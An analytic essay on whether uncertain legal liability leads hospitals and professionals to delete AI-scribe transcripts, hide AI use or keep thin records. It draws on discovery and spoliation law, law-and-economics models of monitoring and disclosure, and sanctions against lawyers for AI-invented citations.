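# Does Uncertain Legal Liability Make AI Use Harder to Oversee?

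## What would it mean for liability to make AI use harder to oversee?

Legal liability is the duty to answer for a harm, usually by paying for it. People who use an AI system often cannot tell in advance whether they, their employer, the software's maker or nobody would be liable if it contributed to a harm. Professionals also have to wonder whether a licensing board might discipline them. One worry is that this uncertainty may itself lead people to hide their use of AI, or to leave as little trace of it as they can, so that nobody can check how well the AI worked.

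An AI scribe is software that records a medical visit, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. The hospital then has a signed note and a word-for-word transcript, and has to decide whether to keep the transcript. In the United States, a risk-management committee under the hospital's lawyers typically makes that decision, according to IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a patient blog's summary of an article by Goodman and Morgan in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The lawyers can see that a patient's attorney might one day demand the transcript, but they have a harder time seeing how it could be useful, and most hospitals reportedly delete it.

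The transcript is useful, first, for checking the note. In a hypothetical case from the same article, a patient describes back pain that is "like fire across the side", hurts to the touch and does not get worse with movement. The scribe's draft has "musculoskeletal back pain" and a plan for physical therapy, but the patient's own words might have pointed to shingles without a rash. A reviewer can catch this with the transcript, but the note alone looks ordinary. Scribes also mix up speakers. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of the technology, describes how a doctor's question can turn into a fact that the patient supposedly reported, and the error is hard to spot because the prose reads naturally.

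A transcript also opens the doctor's side of the conversation to review. Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026), in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, argue that auditors could use transcripts to ask whether a treatment was justified and whether the doctor honestly discussed the non-invasive options. Without them, auditors work from notes, coded data, outcomes and peer review, all of which the paper treats as essential but indirect. (It is a policy argument, with only a pilot study behind it.)

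### Concealment, shadow AI and thin records

The hospital that deletes its transcripts is restricting its record-keeping, which means destroying oversight records early or never creating them. An oversight record is any log, prompt, output, draft, transcript or test result that lets someone later check what an AI system did and how people used it. Even if everyone knows that the hospital uses a scribe, the auditor can no longer compare the scribe's work with the visit, a regulator cannot compile error rates across hospitals, and a court loses the best evidence of what the doctor and patient said to each other, which might have favored either of them.

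Concealment means using AI without telling the manager, client, patient or court concerned, whether or not the employer approved the tool. Even complete logs may not help, because nobody knows there is anything to look for. A supervisor who thinks a person wrote a memo will check it for the mistakes people make.

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools for work without the organization's approval. Records of this use may exist, but they are in personal accounts, where the employer cannot search them or decide how long they are kept. *Confidentiality, Privilege, and Work Product* (2026), a guide from the law firm KJK, notes that free accounts often keep data for shorter periods and offer limited ways to export it. So even an organization that openly tolerates shadow AI may be unable to reconstruct what happened when something goes wrong.

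A doctor who secretly types a patient's symptoms into a personal chatbot account and then deletes the chat shows all of these behaviors at once. They are still worth distinguishing, because a fear that produces one may not produce the others. The malpractice insurer ProAssurance advises physicians to have patients sign a consent form that explains how the listening system works, what data it keeps and when it deletes them. A doctor who follows that advice is open about the AI but may keep hardly any record of it.

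### The legal terms

Most claims over a professional's mistake are negligence claims. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the injured person must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed them a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognizes. A doctor owes the care that prevails in the medical community, known as the standard of care. The profession is still working out how carefully a doctor must proofread an AI scribe's draft, so it is hard to know what that standard requires. An employer may also be liable for its employees' negligence on the job, so the hospital has a stake in the transcript too.

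Professional discipline runs on a separate track. State medical boards investigate complaints and can reprimand or fine a physician, restrict or suspend a license, or revoke it. Inadequate record-keeping is itself among the grounds listed in the FSMB's *About Physician Discipline*, a guide from the federation of those boards, so a doctor who keeps very little in order to feel safe from lawsuits could run into a different problem. (A proper signed note without a transcript would presumably satisfy most boards.)

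Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over relevant records. The federal rules, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, let a party obtain any nonprivileged information that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case, even if a court would not admit it at trial. AI prompts and outputs fall under these rules like other electronic records.

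Privilege keeps certain communications out of discovery. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential exchanges between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that a party or its representative prepares in anticipation of litigation. It is weaker, because an opponent can still get the material by showing a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to obtain the equivalent. An ordinary scribe transcript fits neither description well, because the hospital makes it to write a note.

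Many courts hold that the duty to preserve evidence begins once litigation is reasonably foreseeable. The federal rule on lost electronic evidence, as revised in 2015, builds on that duty and does not cover information lost before it began, according to the committee note reprinted in EDRM's *Rule 37*. Losing evidence after the duty begins is spoliation. If a party lost electronic evidence with the intent to keep it from the other side, a federal court can allow an adverse inference, which is an assumption that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. The court can even end the case in the other side's favor by dismissing it or entering a default judgment.

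Until an organization anticipates a lawsuit, it mostly follows its retention schedule, a standing policy on how long to keep each kind of record. Once it anticipates one, it has to suspend the schedule, which lawyers call a litigation hold. Companies commonly adopt retention policies in part "to keep certain information from getting into the hands of others", the Supreme Court observed in a 2005 passage quoted by the legal news site Mondaq. The Court was overturning the conviction of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm whose staff had destroyed papers about its client Enron. UCLA Health keeps scribe recordings and transcripts for 14 days, according to *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* in the Oman Observer. Patients' attorneys usually file well after the visit, so a two-week schedule will normally have disposed of the transcript before anyone had a reason to save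 it.

### Five claims inside one

"Uncertain liability makes AI use harder to oversee" sounds like a single claim, and people tend to offer evidence for one part of it as though it supported the whole. It needs all of the following to be true:

1. Exposure is uncertain. Even with good advice, the people who use AI cannot learn whether, or for how much, a court or board would hold them responsible.
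2. The people who decide about tools and records know this.
3. It changes what they do: they hide AI use, turn to unapproved tools or keep fewer records than they would under a clear rule.
4. The change leaves someone less able to check the AI or its users.
5. Nothing else explains the change.

It seems fairly safe to say that liability is uncertain, at least in medicine. In September, Medical Economics (2026) described AI scribes as creating "uncharted legal territory" for malpractice. Healthcare Dive reports no public malpractice case tied to one, though such suits are slow and some may be under way. Experts told Healthcare Dive that clinicians are ultimately responsible for errors in their notes, however they produced them. That narrows the uncertainty to how much checking is enough and what status a transcript has. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, an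 interview and observation study, notes that someone could request the transcript in a complaint or lawsuit, and that its standing beside the official record is unsettled.

Decision-makers are warned about discovery. ProAssurance tells physicians to be mindful of discoverability, and *Defining the Discoverability and Privilege of AI-Generated Materials* (Boxer, Delgado and Borneman, 2026) advises businesspeople who use generative AI to ask themselves, "Why do I want this document to exist?" The three lawyers think that courts are applying familiar doctrines to AI in largely predictable ways, and KJK's guide opens with much the same view. They urge caution because they are fairly confident that courts will treat AI records as evidence, not because the law is uncertain, so clearer law would not remove this fear of discovery.

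Whether fewer records means less oversight depends on which records are removed and whether they are kept elsewhere. Alaap Shah, a health lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, recommends keeping system logs and confidence scores out of the clinical record and in a separate technical repository. A hospital that did this would have thinner patient charts but might be no harder to audit. Deleting the transcripts outright would make oversight harder, because nobody could sample them later.

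### What else could explain it

Liability uncertainty is easy to confuse with the severity of liability and with discoverability. Severity is how much a liable party must pay. If a legislature fixed the payment for a harmful scribe error at one million dollars and defined "error" beyond dispute, the uncertainty would be gone, but the hospital would have as much reason as ever to dislike transcripts. Discoverability is the chance that a record ends up in front of a court. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* mentions the exposure that arises when a discoverable transcript differs from the finalized note. A doctor who understands the law perfectly can still fear that exposure.

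Privacy law gives hospitals a separate reason to delete records. The same paper weighs the value of keeping patients' words against rules on data minimization and storage limits, and against the risk that hackers get hold of the recordings. Misrai and colleagues explain that consultation audio will ordinarily count as sensitive health data under European data protection law. They favor deleting it after a short period, but acknowledge that deleting it immediately would prevent anyone from verifying the transcript. A hospital in Toulouse and one in Ohio could therefore delete the same kind of file for different reasons. Storage cost could be another reason, though it is more plausible for years of audio than for text.

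Concealment and shadow AI also have causes other than liability, and most have nothing to do with courts. One is stigma. In an experiment reported by the software company Atlassian, 961 American knowledge workers rated identical work and were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for high-visibility projects if that colleague had disclosed using AI. HRreview's *UK workers 'hide AI use and fear its social implications'* covers a British poll in which about one in four workers thought colleagues would question their ability. Another cause is competition. In a survey by the software firm Ivanti, reported by Fortune (2025), the most common reason for secrecy was a "secret advantage" over peers (36%), ahead of fear of losing one's job (30%).

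People also use unapproved tools because they are quick, or because the approved ones are poor or unknown to them. Fortune (2026) reports that 34% of workers do not know which tools their employer has approved. In a survey covered by TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'*, 29% said that uncertainty about company rules contributed to their reluctance to disclose their AI use. This shows that uncertainty can lead to concealment, but the uncertainty is about the employer's policy. An employee can be unsure whether the handbook permits a chatbot without thinking about who would have to compensate an injured customer.

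### Telling the causes apart

The easiest evidence to gather is the reasons people give. These are useful, especially when they are surprising, but they are not enough to establish the whole claim. Hospitals have not been publishing their transcript policies, so Goodman and Morgan's account of them relies on conversations with colleagues and discussions in research and legal networks. And a hospital lawyer who answers "liability" could mean that the rules are unclear, that the damages are ruinous, or that transcripts are useful evidence in court.

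Comparisons between places or periods with different rules can do better, provided the rules differ in a way that separates the possible causes. If a state spelled out how doctors must review AI drafts, left damages and discovery alone, and its hospitals then began to keep transcripts, uncertainty would be the likely reason they hadn't kept them before. If hospitals responded only when a state shielded transcripts from discovery, fear that the transcripts would be used against them in court would explain more. If they responded to neither change, the reason might be privacy, cost or the vendor's settings. Microsoft, for example, stores its scribe's files for up to 90 days, and a customer may never have thought about that limit. Real comparisons will be harder to interpret because the states that pass such laws differ in other ways too.

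Researchers could isolate the effect of uncertainty by telling one group of hospital managers that a harmful error will cost exactly $100,000, and another that it will cost either nothing or $200,000 with equal odds. Both groups would face the same average cost and the same chance that the transcript reaches a court. If the second group chose to delete more transcripts, uncertainty would be the cause. This experiment is limited because managers face no real consequences for their answers on a questionnaire.

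All of these tests have to allow for the opposite effect, in which legal uncertainty leads people to keep more records. Before 2015, federal appeals courts applied different standards for punishing the loss of electronic evidence, and the rules committee concluded that litigants had responded by spending too much effort and money on preservation. That uncertainty, however, was about the penalty for losing records, not about liability for an underlying harm. Doctors also have a tradition of keeping records to protect themselves, and Misrai and colleagues note that a transcript showing sound reasoning can help a clinician in litigation. They also worry that fear of later scrutiny could make doctors tailor what they say to the recording. The hospital would then have many transcripts, but each would be slightly less informative about how the doctor thinks.

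Fear of liability might also keep the hospital from buying the scribe. There would be no transcripts in that case either, so measuring the effect on oversight requires knowing how much AI an organization uses as well as how many records it keeps.

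## What does the economics of liability predict about keeping records?

Economists usually model a choice like the hospital's by comparing expected costs, multiplying each possible loss by its probability. Suppose the hospital is deciding whether to keep its scribe's logs: the transcript, the draft note and a history of the doctor's corrections. If it keeps none, there is a 2% chance each year that the scribe contributes to a harm and the patient brings a claim. The hospital then has a 30% chance of losing the case, which would cost it $1,000,000. Its expected cost is 2% × 30% × $1,000,000, or $6,000 a year.

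Logs help the hospital catch some errors before they hurt anyone, which lowers the chance of a claim to 1.6%. They also give the patient's lawyer more evidence, so the hospital's chance of losing may go up. If storage is free, keeping logs saves the hospital money only when its chance of losing with them is below 37.5%. At 37.5%, the expected cost is 1.6% × 37.5% × $1,000,000 = $6,000, the same as without logs. At 40%, it is $6,400. A hospital that considered only its legal costs would then delete the logs to save $400, even though more of its patients would get hurt.

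These figures are invented, but one feature of them is general: the size of the loss cancels out. If losing cost $10,000,000, the hospital would be comparing $60,000 with $64,000, and deleting would still be cheaper. Logs that prevent a fifth of claims are worth keeping as long as they raise the chance of losing by less than a quarter, whatever the damages are. Severity raises the stakes of the choice without changing which option is cheaper. (Storage costs complicate this a little. At $400 a year they would lower the break-even point to 35%, and larger damages would push it back up toward 37.5%, so heavier liability would slightly favor keeping logs.)

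The papers economists would turn to here are decades old and concern corporate crime, railroad sparks and product testing. Each helps explain where one of the numbers comes from, though none is about deleting transcripts.

### Monitoring that exposes the firm

The higher chance of losing is a version of a problem in corporate criminal law. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen 1994) argues that a firm liable for its employees' crimes may have a reason not to monitor them, because monitoring can reveal crimes the firm will have to pay for. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997) develops the idea for strict liability, under which a firm pays for its employees' wrongs however careful it was. The paper assumes that the firm maximizes profit, that employees often cannot afford to pay for the harm they do, and that monitoring will not deter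 every wrong.

Some safeguards, such as tighter security at a drug warehouse, make misconduct harder without affecting the chance that the authorities catch the firm. Strict liability gives the firm good reason to adopt these, as long as the expected penalty matches the harm. Other safeguards, such as taping brokers' customer calls, deter misconduct by making it more likely to be detected. The firm has less reason to adopt these, because they also raise its expected penalty for any misconduct they fail to deter. Arlen and Kraakman call this a "perverse effect" of strict liability, and it can be strong enough to stop a firm from monitoring at all.

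Scribe logs both prevent errors and make them visible, as many real safeguards do. In the example, preventing errors reduces claims from 2% to 1.6%, while making errors visible raises the hospital's chance of losing. The problem is smaller when the hospital's responsibility is obvious without the log. If a surgeon operates on the wrong knee, a log may help show how it happened without adding much to the hospital's liability. By contrast, the patient whose shingles went into the note as a muscle problem has a much weaker case without the transcript.

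Arlen and Kraakman favor a high penalty, reduced for firms that monitor, investigate and report. If liability depended only on whether a firm fulfilled these duties, a diligent firm would not pay for the harm it still caused and would take on too much risky activity. Tying part of the penalty to these duties also makes a firm's promise to investigate more believable. Under strict liability, a firm may prefer not to investigate once something has gone wrong, and employees who expect this have less to fear from a policy of reviewing logs.

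The analysis mostly concerns intentional wrongdoing, which employees try to hide. Arlen and Kraakman think its basic structure also applies to accidents under strict liability, but a claim about a scribe would usually be for negligence. In a negligence case, a log can help the hospital by showing that it was careful. The result in the example also depends on whether the chance of losing with logs is 33% or 43%, which cannot be determined from theory.

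### Care when nobody knows the standard

In a negligence case, the chance of losing depends on where the court sets the standard of care. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, modeled a defendant who has to choose how careful to be before finding out. (Economists usually cite the journal version from 1986.)

The defendant picks a level of risk, x. A higher x brings it a benefit, B(x), such as the money a railroad saves by spending less on spark arresters. It also imposes an expected cost, L(x), on other people, such as farmers whose fields burn. The best level for society, x*, is where a little more risk would add exactly as much to the cost as to the benefit. The court will find the defendant liable if x turns out to be above the legal limit, and the defendant knows only how likely each possible limit is. Let F(x) be the resulting chance of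 liability. If a liable defendant pays for the whole harm, its expected payoff is

B(x) − F(x)L(x)

and at x* its net gain from taking slightly more risk is

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*)

where the prime marks stand for rates of change. The part before the minus sign is the additional harm that the defendant expects to get away with, since the court may not find it liable. The part after it is the cost of being more likely to have to pay for everything. If the total is positive, the defendant will take too much risk, and if it is negative, too little.

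Suppose the hospital's doctors already spend the ideal amount of time proofreading the scribe's drafts. The remaining errors cause $20,000 of expected harm a year, and the hospital has a 50% chance of being liable for it. Proofreading for a minute less per note would save $1,000 of staff time and cause $1,000 of additional harm, of which the hospital expects to pay half. The cut would therefore leave the hospital $500 better off if its chance of liability stayed the same. But if the cut also raises that chance by five percentage points, the hospital expects to pay another $1,000 (5% of $20,000) and would do better to proofread for longer than the ideal. If the cut raises the chance by only one point, the hospital expects to pay only another $200 and will cut the time.

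Uncertainty about the legal standard can produce too much care or too little, even among defendants who do not mind risk. Calfee and Craswell show that too much care can be likely even when courts are equally prone to err in either direction. The result depends on how courts calculate damages. If a liable defendant pays only for the harm beyond what lawful conduct would have caused, a slight violation costs almost nothing, and uncertainty in the model can lead to too little care but not too much.

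The model assumes that every defendant faces the same costs and benefits, and it leaves out records. If nothing shows how long the doctors proofread, cutting a minute per note would hardly affect the hospital's chance of losing, and the hospital would gain nearly the full $500. A log that lets the court see careful work gives the hospital a reason to do it. It seems to follow that an organization's decisions about care and about records depend on each other, because one that plans to be careful also has more use for logs.

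### Is it safer not to know?

Logs also let the hospital find out how risky its scribe is, and sometimes the hospital is legally better off not knowing. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell 1992) analyzes how liability affects whether people learn about a risk before they choose their precautions. Under strict liability they pay for all the harm, so learning about the risk is worth as much to them as it is to society. Under negligence, the value of learning to them depends on whether courts judge them by what they knew or by what they should have found out.

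Suppose there is a 10% chance that the scribe garbles drug names. If it does, it will cause $50,000 of harm unless the hospital pays $10,000 for a fix. Reviewing the logs for the problem costs $2,000. Without a review, the hospital should not pay for the fix, which costs more than the expected harm of $5,000. If it reviews the logs, it pays for the fix only when it finds the problem, so its expected cost is $2,000 plus 10% of $10,000, or $3,000. The review is worth doing because this is less than the $5,000 of expected harm.

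A strictly liable hospital would spend $3,000 to review the logs, because it would otherwise expect to pay the $5,000 itself. If a court asks only whether the hospital acted reasonably on what it knew, a hospital that never looked owes nothing, so it has no legal reason to spend the $3,000. If the court asks what a reasonable hospital would have discovered, the hospital can again expect to pay $5,000 if it doesn't look, so it will review the logs. Shavell found that negligence rules lead to good decisions when they require or assume a sensible amount of research, while other negligence rules can lead to too little research or too much.

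This analysis leaves out insurance, which makes ignorance cheaper for the policyholder unless the insurer checks. It also covers only what the hospital knows, not what anyone else can later prove. The hospital could learn what it needs by studying its logs for a month, fix the drug names and then delete the logs. A regulator could then no longer check its work.

### What a missing record suggests

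*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite 1984, published as an article in 1985) studies a related choice by sellers and shows that a duty to disclose test results can lead to less testing. In a simple case, a product is equally likely to be worth $100 or nothing to buyers, a test costs $5, and buyers cannot see whether a seller has run it. If sellers may withhold bad results, buyers will suspect that a silent seller is withholding one and will pay nothing. The seller does better to test and publish any good result, which earns $45 on average after the cost of the test. If the law instead makes sellers disclose whatever results they have, buyers can infer that a silent seller has not tested. They will then pay the average value of $50, and the seller saves the $5 by not testing.

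Discovery resembles that duty, and a hospital with a two-week deletion schedule can truthfully answer that it has no logs to hand over. If the court draws no conclusion from this, the hospital gives up little by deleting logs that might hurt it. Suppose instead that missing logs make the court suspicious and raise the hospital's chance of losing without them from 30% to 45%. Its expected cost is then $9,000, and keeping logs pays as long as the chance of losing with them is below 56.25%. At 40%, where deletion used to save $400, it now costs $2,600. (The federal rule on lost evidence would not normally support this suspicion if the logs expired on schedule before anyone could foresee a claim.)

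The same reasoning applies when some logs help the hospital and others hurt it. Imagine that in 70% of cases the log shows a doctor checking the note carefully, which cuts the hospital's chance of losing to 10%, and that in the other 30% it shows carelessness, which raises the chance to 90%. The average chance of losing is 34%, so under the original assumptions the hospital should keep all its logs. It would do even better by keeping only the favorable ones if missing logs left it with the usual 30% chance of losing, because its average would then fall to 16%. But a court that knew about this practice would treat every missing log as damaging, and the hospital would gain nothing.

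Economists call this process "unraveling." Those with good news reveal it, which makes silence look worse, until nearly everyone reveals what they have. Unraveling often fails to happen in real markets, and the reasons are a central topic of Dranove and Jin's literature review *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010). One obstacle in malpractice cases is that a juror may not know a transcript existed.

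The seller in Matthews and Postlewaite's model uses tests to inform buyers. A hospital has a further reason to keep its logs, because it can also use them to improve care. Organizations also choose what kind of record to make. In *Test Design*, a later model in which sellers decide both what to test and what to disclose, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. A hospital with the same freedom might keep a ticked box for "clinician reviewed the draft" and delete the transcript. It would have a record for every visit, but an auditor could learn very little from those records.

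### When uncertainty changes the choice

Now suppose the hospital does not know how courts will treat logs, and thinks its chance of losing if it has them is equally likely to be 20% or 60%. The expected cost is $3,200 at 20% and $9,600 at 60%, which averages to $6,400, the same as for a known 40% chance. The average is also $6,400 if the hospital considers every chance from 20% to 60% equally likely. A hospital that cares only about its average cost, which economists call risk-neutral, therefore has no reason to act differently than it would if it knew the chance was 40%.

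The expected cost is q × p × D, where q is the chance of a claim, p is the chance of losing it and D is the damages. Severity is the size of D, and liability uncertainty is how widely the hospital's beliefs about p or D spread around their averages. A wider spread does not change the expected cost if the averages stay the same, so risk-neutral managers would be indifferent between a certain cost of $100,000 and a coin flip between nothing and $200,000. The model therefore needs another assumption for uncertainty to affect record-keeping.

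Risk aversion, a willingness to pay extra to avoid a gamble, is the usual explanation, but it doesn't apply to a hospital facing one possible claim with a fixed $1,000,000 at stake. If the hospital keeps its logs, it has a 0.64% chance each year of losing the million, whether its chance of losing a claim is known to be 40% or is equally likely to be 20% or 60%. Risk aversion therefore gives it no reason to prefer one situation to the other. Risk aversion starts to matter when the amount is uncertain, or when one legal question decides many cases. A chain of 1,000 such hospitals would face about 16 claims a year. With a known 40% chance of losing each, it could budget for about $6.4 million. If the courts might settle on either 20% or 60%, it has to prepare for either $3.2 million or $9.6 million. Neither the chain nor its insurer can average out this uncertainty by adding more hospitals,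 because the same ruling affects them all.

Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds, can change whether a hospital keeps its logs even when it faces only a single claim. Suppose the chance of losing with logs is either 15% or 55%, with an average of 35%. The expected cost is then $5,600, so a risk-neutral hospital keeps its logs. A cautious manager who gives the bad possibility twice as much weight as the good one will act as though the chance were about 42% and the cost about $6,700, and will delete them. If a court ruling then fixed the chance at 35%, the same manager would keep them. This is probably the clearest case of uncertainty about liability leading a hospital to delete records, because the damages and the average chance of losing are the same before and after the ruling.

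The same caution can favor keeping records if the uncertainty is about what happens without them. If missing logs might mean a 30% or a 60% chance of losing, the manager who gives double weight to bad news will treat the average of 45% as 50%, and deletion will seem to cost $10,000 instead of $9,000. In economic theory, uncertainty can therefore lead to more or fewer records, depending on whether people are less sure about the consequences of keeping them or of not keeping them.

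Pessimism can look like ambiguity aversion to an observer. A manager who is convinced that keeping logs means a 50% chance of losing a lawsuit, when the true chance is 35%, will delete them without feeling uncertain about the odds. More accurate information about those odds would change the decision even if the law stayed vague.

Uncertainty can also raise the average cost, which matters even to risk-neutral firms. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, found this for targeted enforcement, which they describe on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) as enforcement that becomes more likely the further a firm departs from what the law demands. Suppose courts turn out to be either lenient toward hospitals with logs (a 0.8% chance of a claim and a 20% chance of losing it) or strict (2.4% and 60%). The averages are still 1.6% and 40%, but the expected cost rises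 to $8,000 because most claims come when the hospital is likely to lose. Baker and Raskolnikov argue that a firm can recover only a little of such a loss by adjusting its behavior. They think this helps to explain why large companies will accept less favorable rules if the rules are clear. The added cost would count against keeping logs only if the uncertainty were about how courts treat the logs. Vague law on AI scribes in general would raise the hospital's costs with or without them.

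### What the models predict

If uncertainty causes organizations to keep thin records, they should keep more once a rule becomes clear, even if the rule doesn't change damages or the average chance of losing a case. The response should be strongest among people who cannot spread the risk, such as a doctor in solo practice or any professional worried about discipline, since insurance cannot restore a lost license. Large insured hospitals should respond less, unless a single ruling would affect all their cases.

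A cap on damages should have little effect on record keeping by itself, because in the example it lowers the cost of both options in the same proportion. If hospitals did start keeping transcripts after a cap, they had probably feared a ruinous judgment, a fear the simple model leaves out. If hospitals have been deleting logs because of what a court might do with them, a law that kept logs out of court should have a larger effect than a cap, and so should a penalty for missing logs.

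We should also expect organizations to keep records that tend to clear them. If logs lowered the hospital's chance of losing to 20%, its expected cost would be $3,200, and the logs would be worth keeping even if they prevented no claims. Hospitals might therefore keep timestamps showing that doctors reviewed their drafts but delete the transcripts. However, privacy concerns and storage costs could lead them to do the same, because timestamps are small and reveal little about the patient. Liability would be a more likely explanation if a hospital kept transcripts of the visits where they usually help its defense, such as conversations about consent to surgery, and deleted equally sensitive transcripts of other visits.

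Finally, employees may want different records from the ones their employer wants. Suppose the chance of losing with logs is 35%, so the hospital keeps them. The doctor does not pay the $1,000,000 but would lose $200,000 in earnings if a lost case led to dismissal or discipline. Suppose this happens after half of lost cases when a log shows who approved the error, and after one in ten when there is no log. The doctor's expected cost is then $560 a year with logs and $120 without, which is a reason to use a personal account that the hospital cannot search. Arlen and Kraakman note that firms cover their employees' expected liability for accidents, through higher wages or by paying the claims, which should bring employees' interests closer to the firm's. Compensating a doctor for a damaged career is harder. A hospital that logs everything could therefore end up with better records of its approved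 scribe and more shadow AI.

A log might also clear the doctor and hurt the hospital. If it shows that the doctor corrected the draft and the software put the error back, it would raise questions about why the hospital bought the product. The managers who set the retention schedule also have their own interests. If lawyers decide, they will see the cases that the hospital might lose because of a transcript, while the benefit of catching errors goes mostly to the clinical staff. Hospitals where clinicians have a say in the schedule are therefore likely to keep transcripts longer than other hospitals under the same law.

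## How uncertain is legal exposure for professionals who use AI?

A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for what is in it, including any case that a chatbot made up. That rule is clear, although the lawyer cannot know whether anyone will notice the invented case or how severe the penalty would be. Medical regulators similarly tell physicians that they are responsible for the AI. But a malpractice case depends on whether the physician was careful enough, and there is very little case law on how careful a physician has to be with AI.

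### Lawyers and invented citations

The American Bar Association (ABA) set out lawyers' duties when using AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. According to LawNext (2024), the opinion says lawyers should have a reasonable understanding of the AI tools they use and should never submit AI output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review". The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers could disagree about how thoroughly to check an AI summary of 10,000 emails, since reading every email would make the summary largely unnecessary, but there is almost no room for argument about a citation in a brief, which the lawyer can look up. This is also true when the lawyer uses specialist software. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which leading legal research tools made things up 17% to 33% of the time.

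Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions involving AI-invented material. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), it had reached 2,334 cases by late November. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes mostly to better AI. Most of the Americans in the database were representing themselves. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in the October version: 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026.

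Only 116 of those 587 entries record a professional sanction. The lawyer had to pay in 158 of the 587. The median payment was $3,000, but one was $110,204. These sums include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. Nobody knows how many invented citations have gone unnoticed, so a lawyer can't use these figures to work out the chance of a penalty.

Similar errors can also lead to different penalties. On April 29, 2026, according to Charlotin's database, a federal court in Kansas warned a lawyer over one false quotation. A week earlier, a federal court in California had made another lawyer pay $1,000 for two false quotations and referred the matter to the bar. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over the same brief but sanctioned only two of them. The third, who took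 responsibility, said he had received the filing at the last minute.

Honesty explains some of this variation. In June, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit suspended a lawyer for six months over a brief with invented material and false statements about how he had used AI. The court wrote that it might have imposed a lighter sanction if the lawyers in the case had disclosed the AI use and apologized when they first corrected the brief. The suspension led the Board of Immigration Appeals to bar him from the immigration courts for six months too, in *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (2026). *'Out of character'* (Mach, 2026) reports that a Canadian tribunal also imposed a six-month suspension on a lawyer who had lied about using ChatGPT. She had practiced for 30 years without any discipline.

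These penalties give lawyers a strong reason to report their own errors only if they expect someone else to find them. Suppose a lawyer discovers an invented case in a filed brief. Reporting it will cost $1,000, while saying nothing will cost $80,000 in fines and lost income if someone notices and nothing otherwise. Silence is cheaper on average only if the chance that someone notices is below 1.25%. The chance is higher than that for an invented case, because opposing lawyers look up citations, but it may be lower for a subtler error, such as a real case that the AI has slightly misdescribed.

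Lawyers face uncertainty about liability, but mostly about how likely a penalty is and how large it would be. A published scale of penalties might reduce that uncertainty, but another ABA opinion restating the duty to check citations would do little. Even cases that reach a judge leave a poor record of which AI tool was used. The database lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers.

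### Doctors and the standard of care

Medical boards start from a similar principle. FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), which state boards can adopt or ignore, states that the physician is "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and should answer for any harm. A doctor needs a reason to follow an AI recommendation, and following one without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the recommendation should write down why. Even if the system is too complex for anyone to trace its reasoning, the doctor should offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its answer.

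A doctor can learn from this who is responsible, but not what would count as enough care. A radiologist may read 50 scans in a day with an AI system that marks possible abnormalities, many of them false alarms. It may be unclear whether a sentence in the report is enough for each mark the radiologist dismisses, or whether a second radiologist should look. A board might accept precautions that a jury would find inadequate, because the board decides whether to discipline the radiologist and the jury decides whether to compensate the patient.

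Court decisions would normally fill in such details, but few have involved medical AI. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) say they ran experiments partly because real negligence cases are scarce. Most malpractice claims settle privately, and those that go to trial take years, so courts may not rule on today's systems until after hospitals have replaced them.

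The principle is less settled when a doctor is barely involved. In May 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) set up a group to write recommendations or model guidelines for medical AI, especially tools that work "with limited or no direct physician supervision". Companies are testing such tools for diagnosis and prescribing, according to FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026). Boards license physicians and have no direct power over software. If an AI system renews a prescription that no doctor has looked at, it is unclear whom a board could discipline, or whether the system was practicing medicine. A lawyer who submits a fake citation doesn't face this kind of doctrinal uncertainty.

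### Dividing the blame

According to Law360, the federation's guidance leaves the onus on doctors even when their employer supplies the AI. That may be right for discipline, but in a lawsuit the patient could sue the doctor for missing something, the hospital for its employee's negligence or for choosing a bad system, and the vendor for selling a defective one. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review of the field, calls the law on dividing responsibility among them ambiguous. One difficulty is causation. If nobody can reconstruct why the AI missed a tumor, it is hard to say whether the developer tested it badly or the radiologist relied on it too much.

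Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome from AI, and another 41% favored sharing it with the manufacturer.

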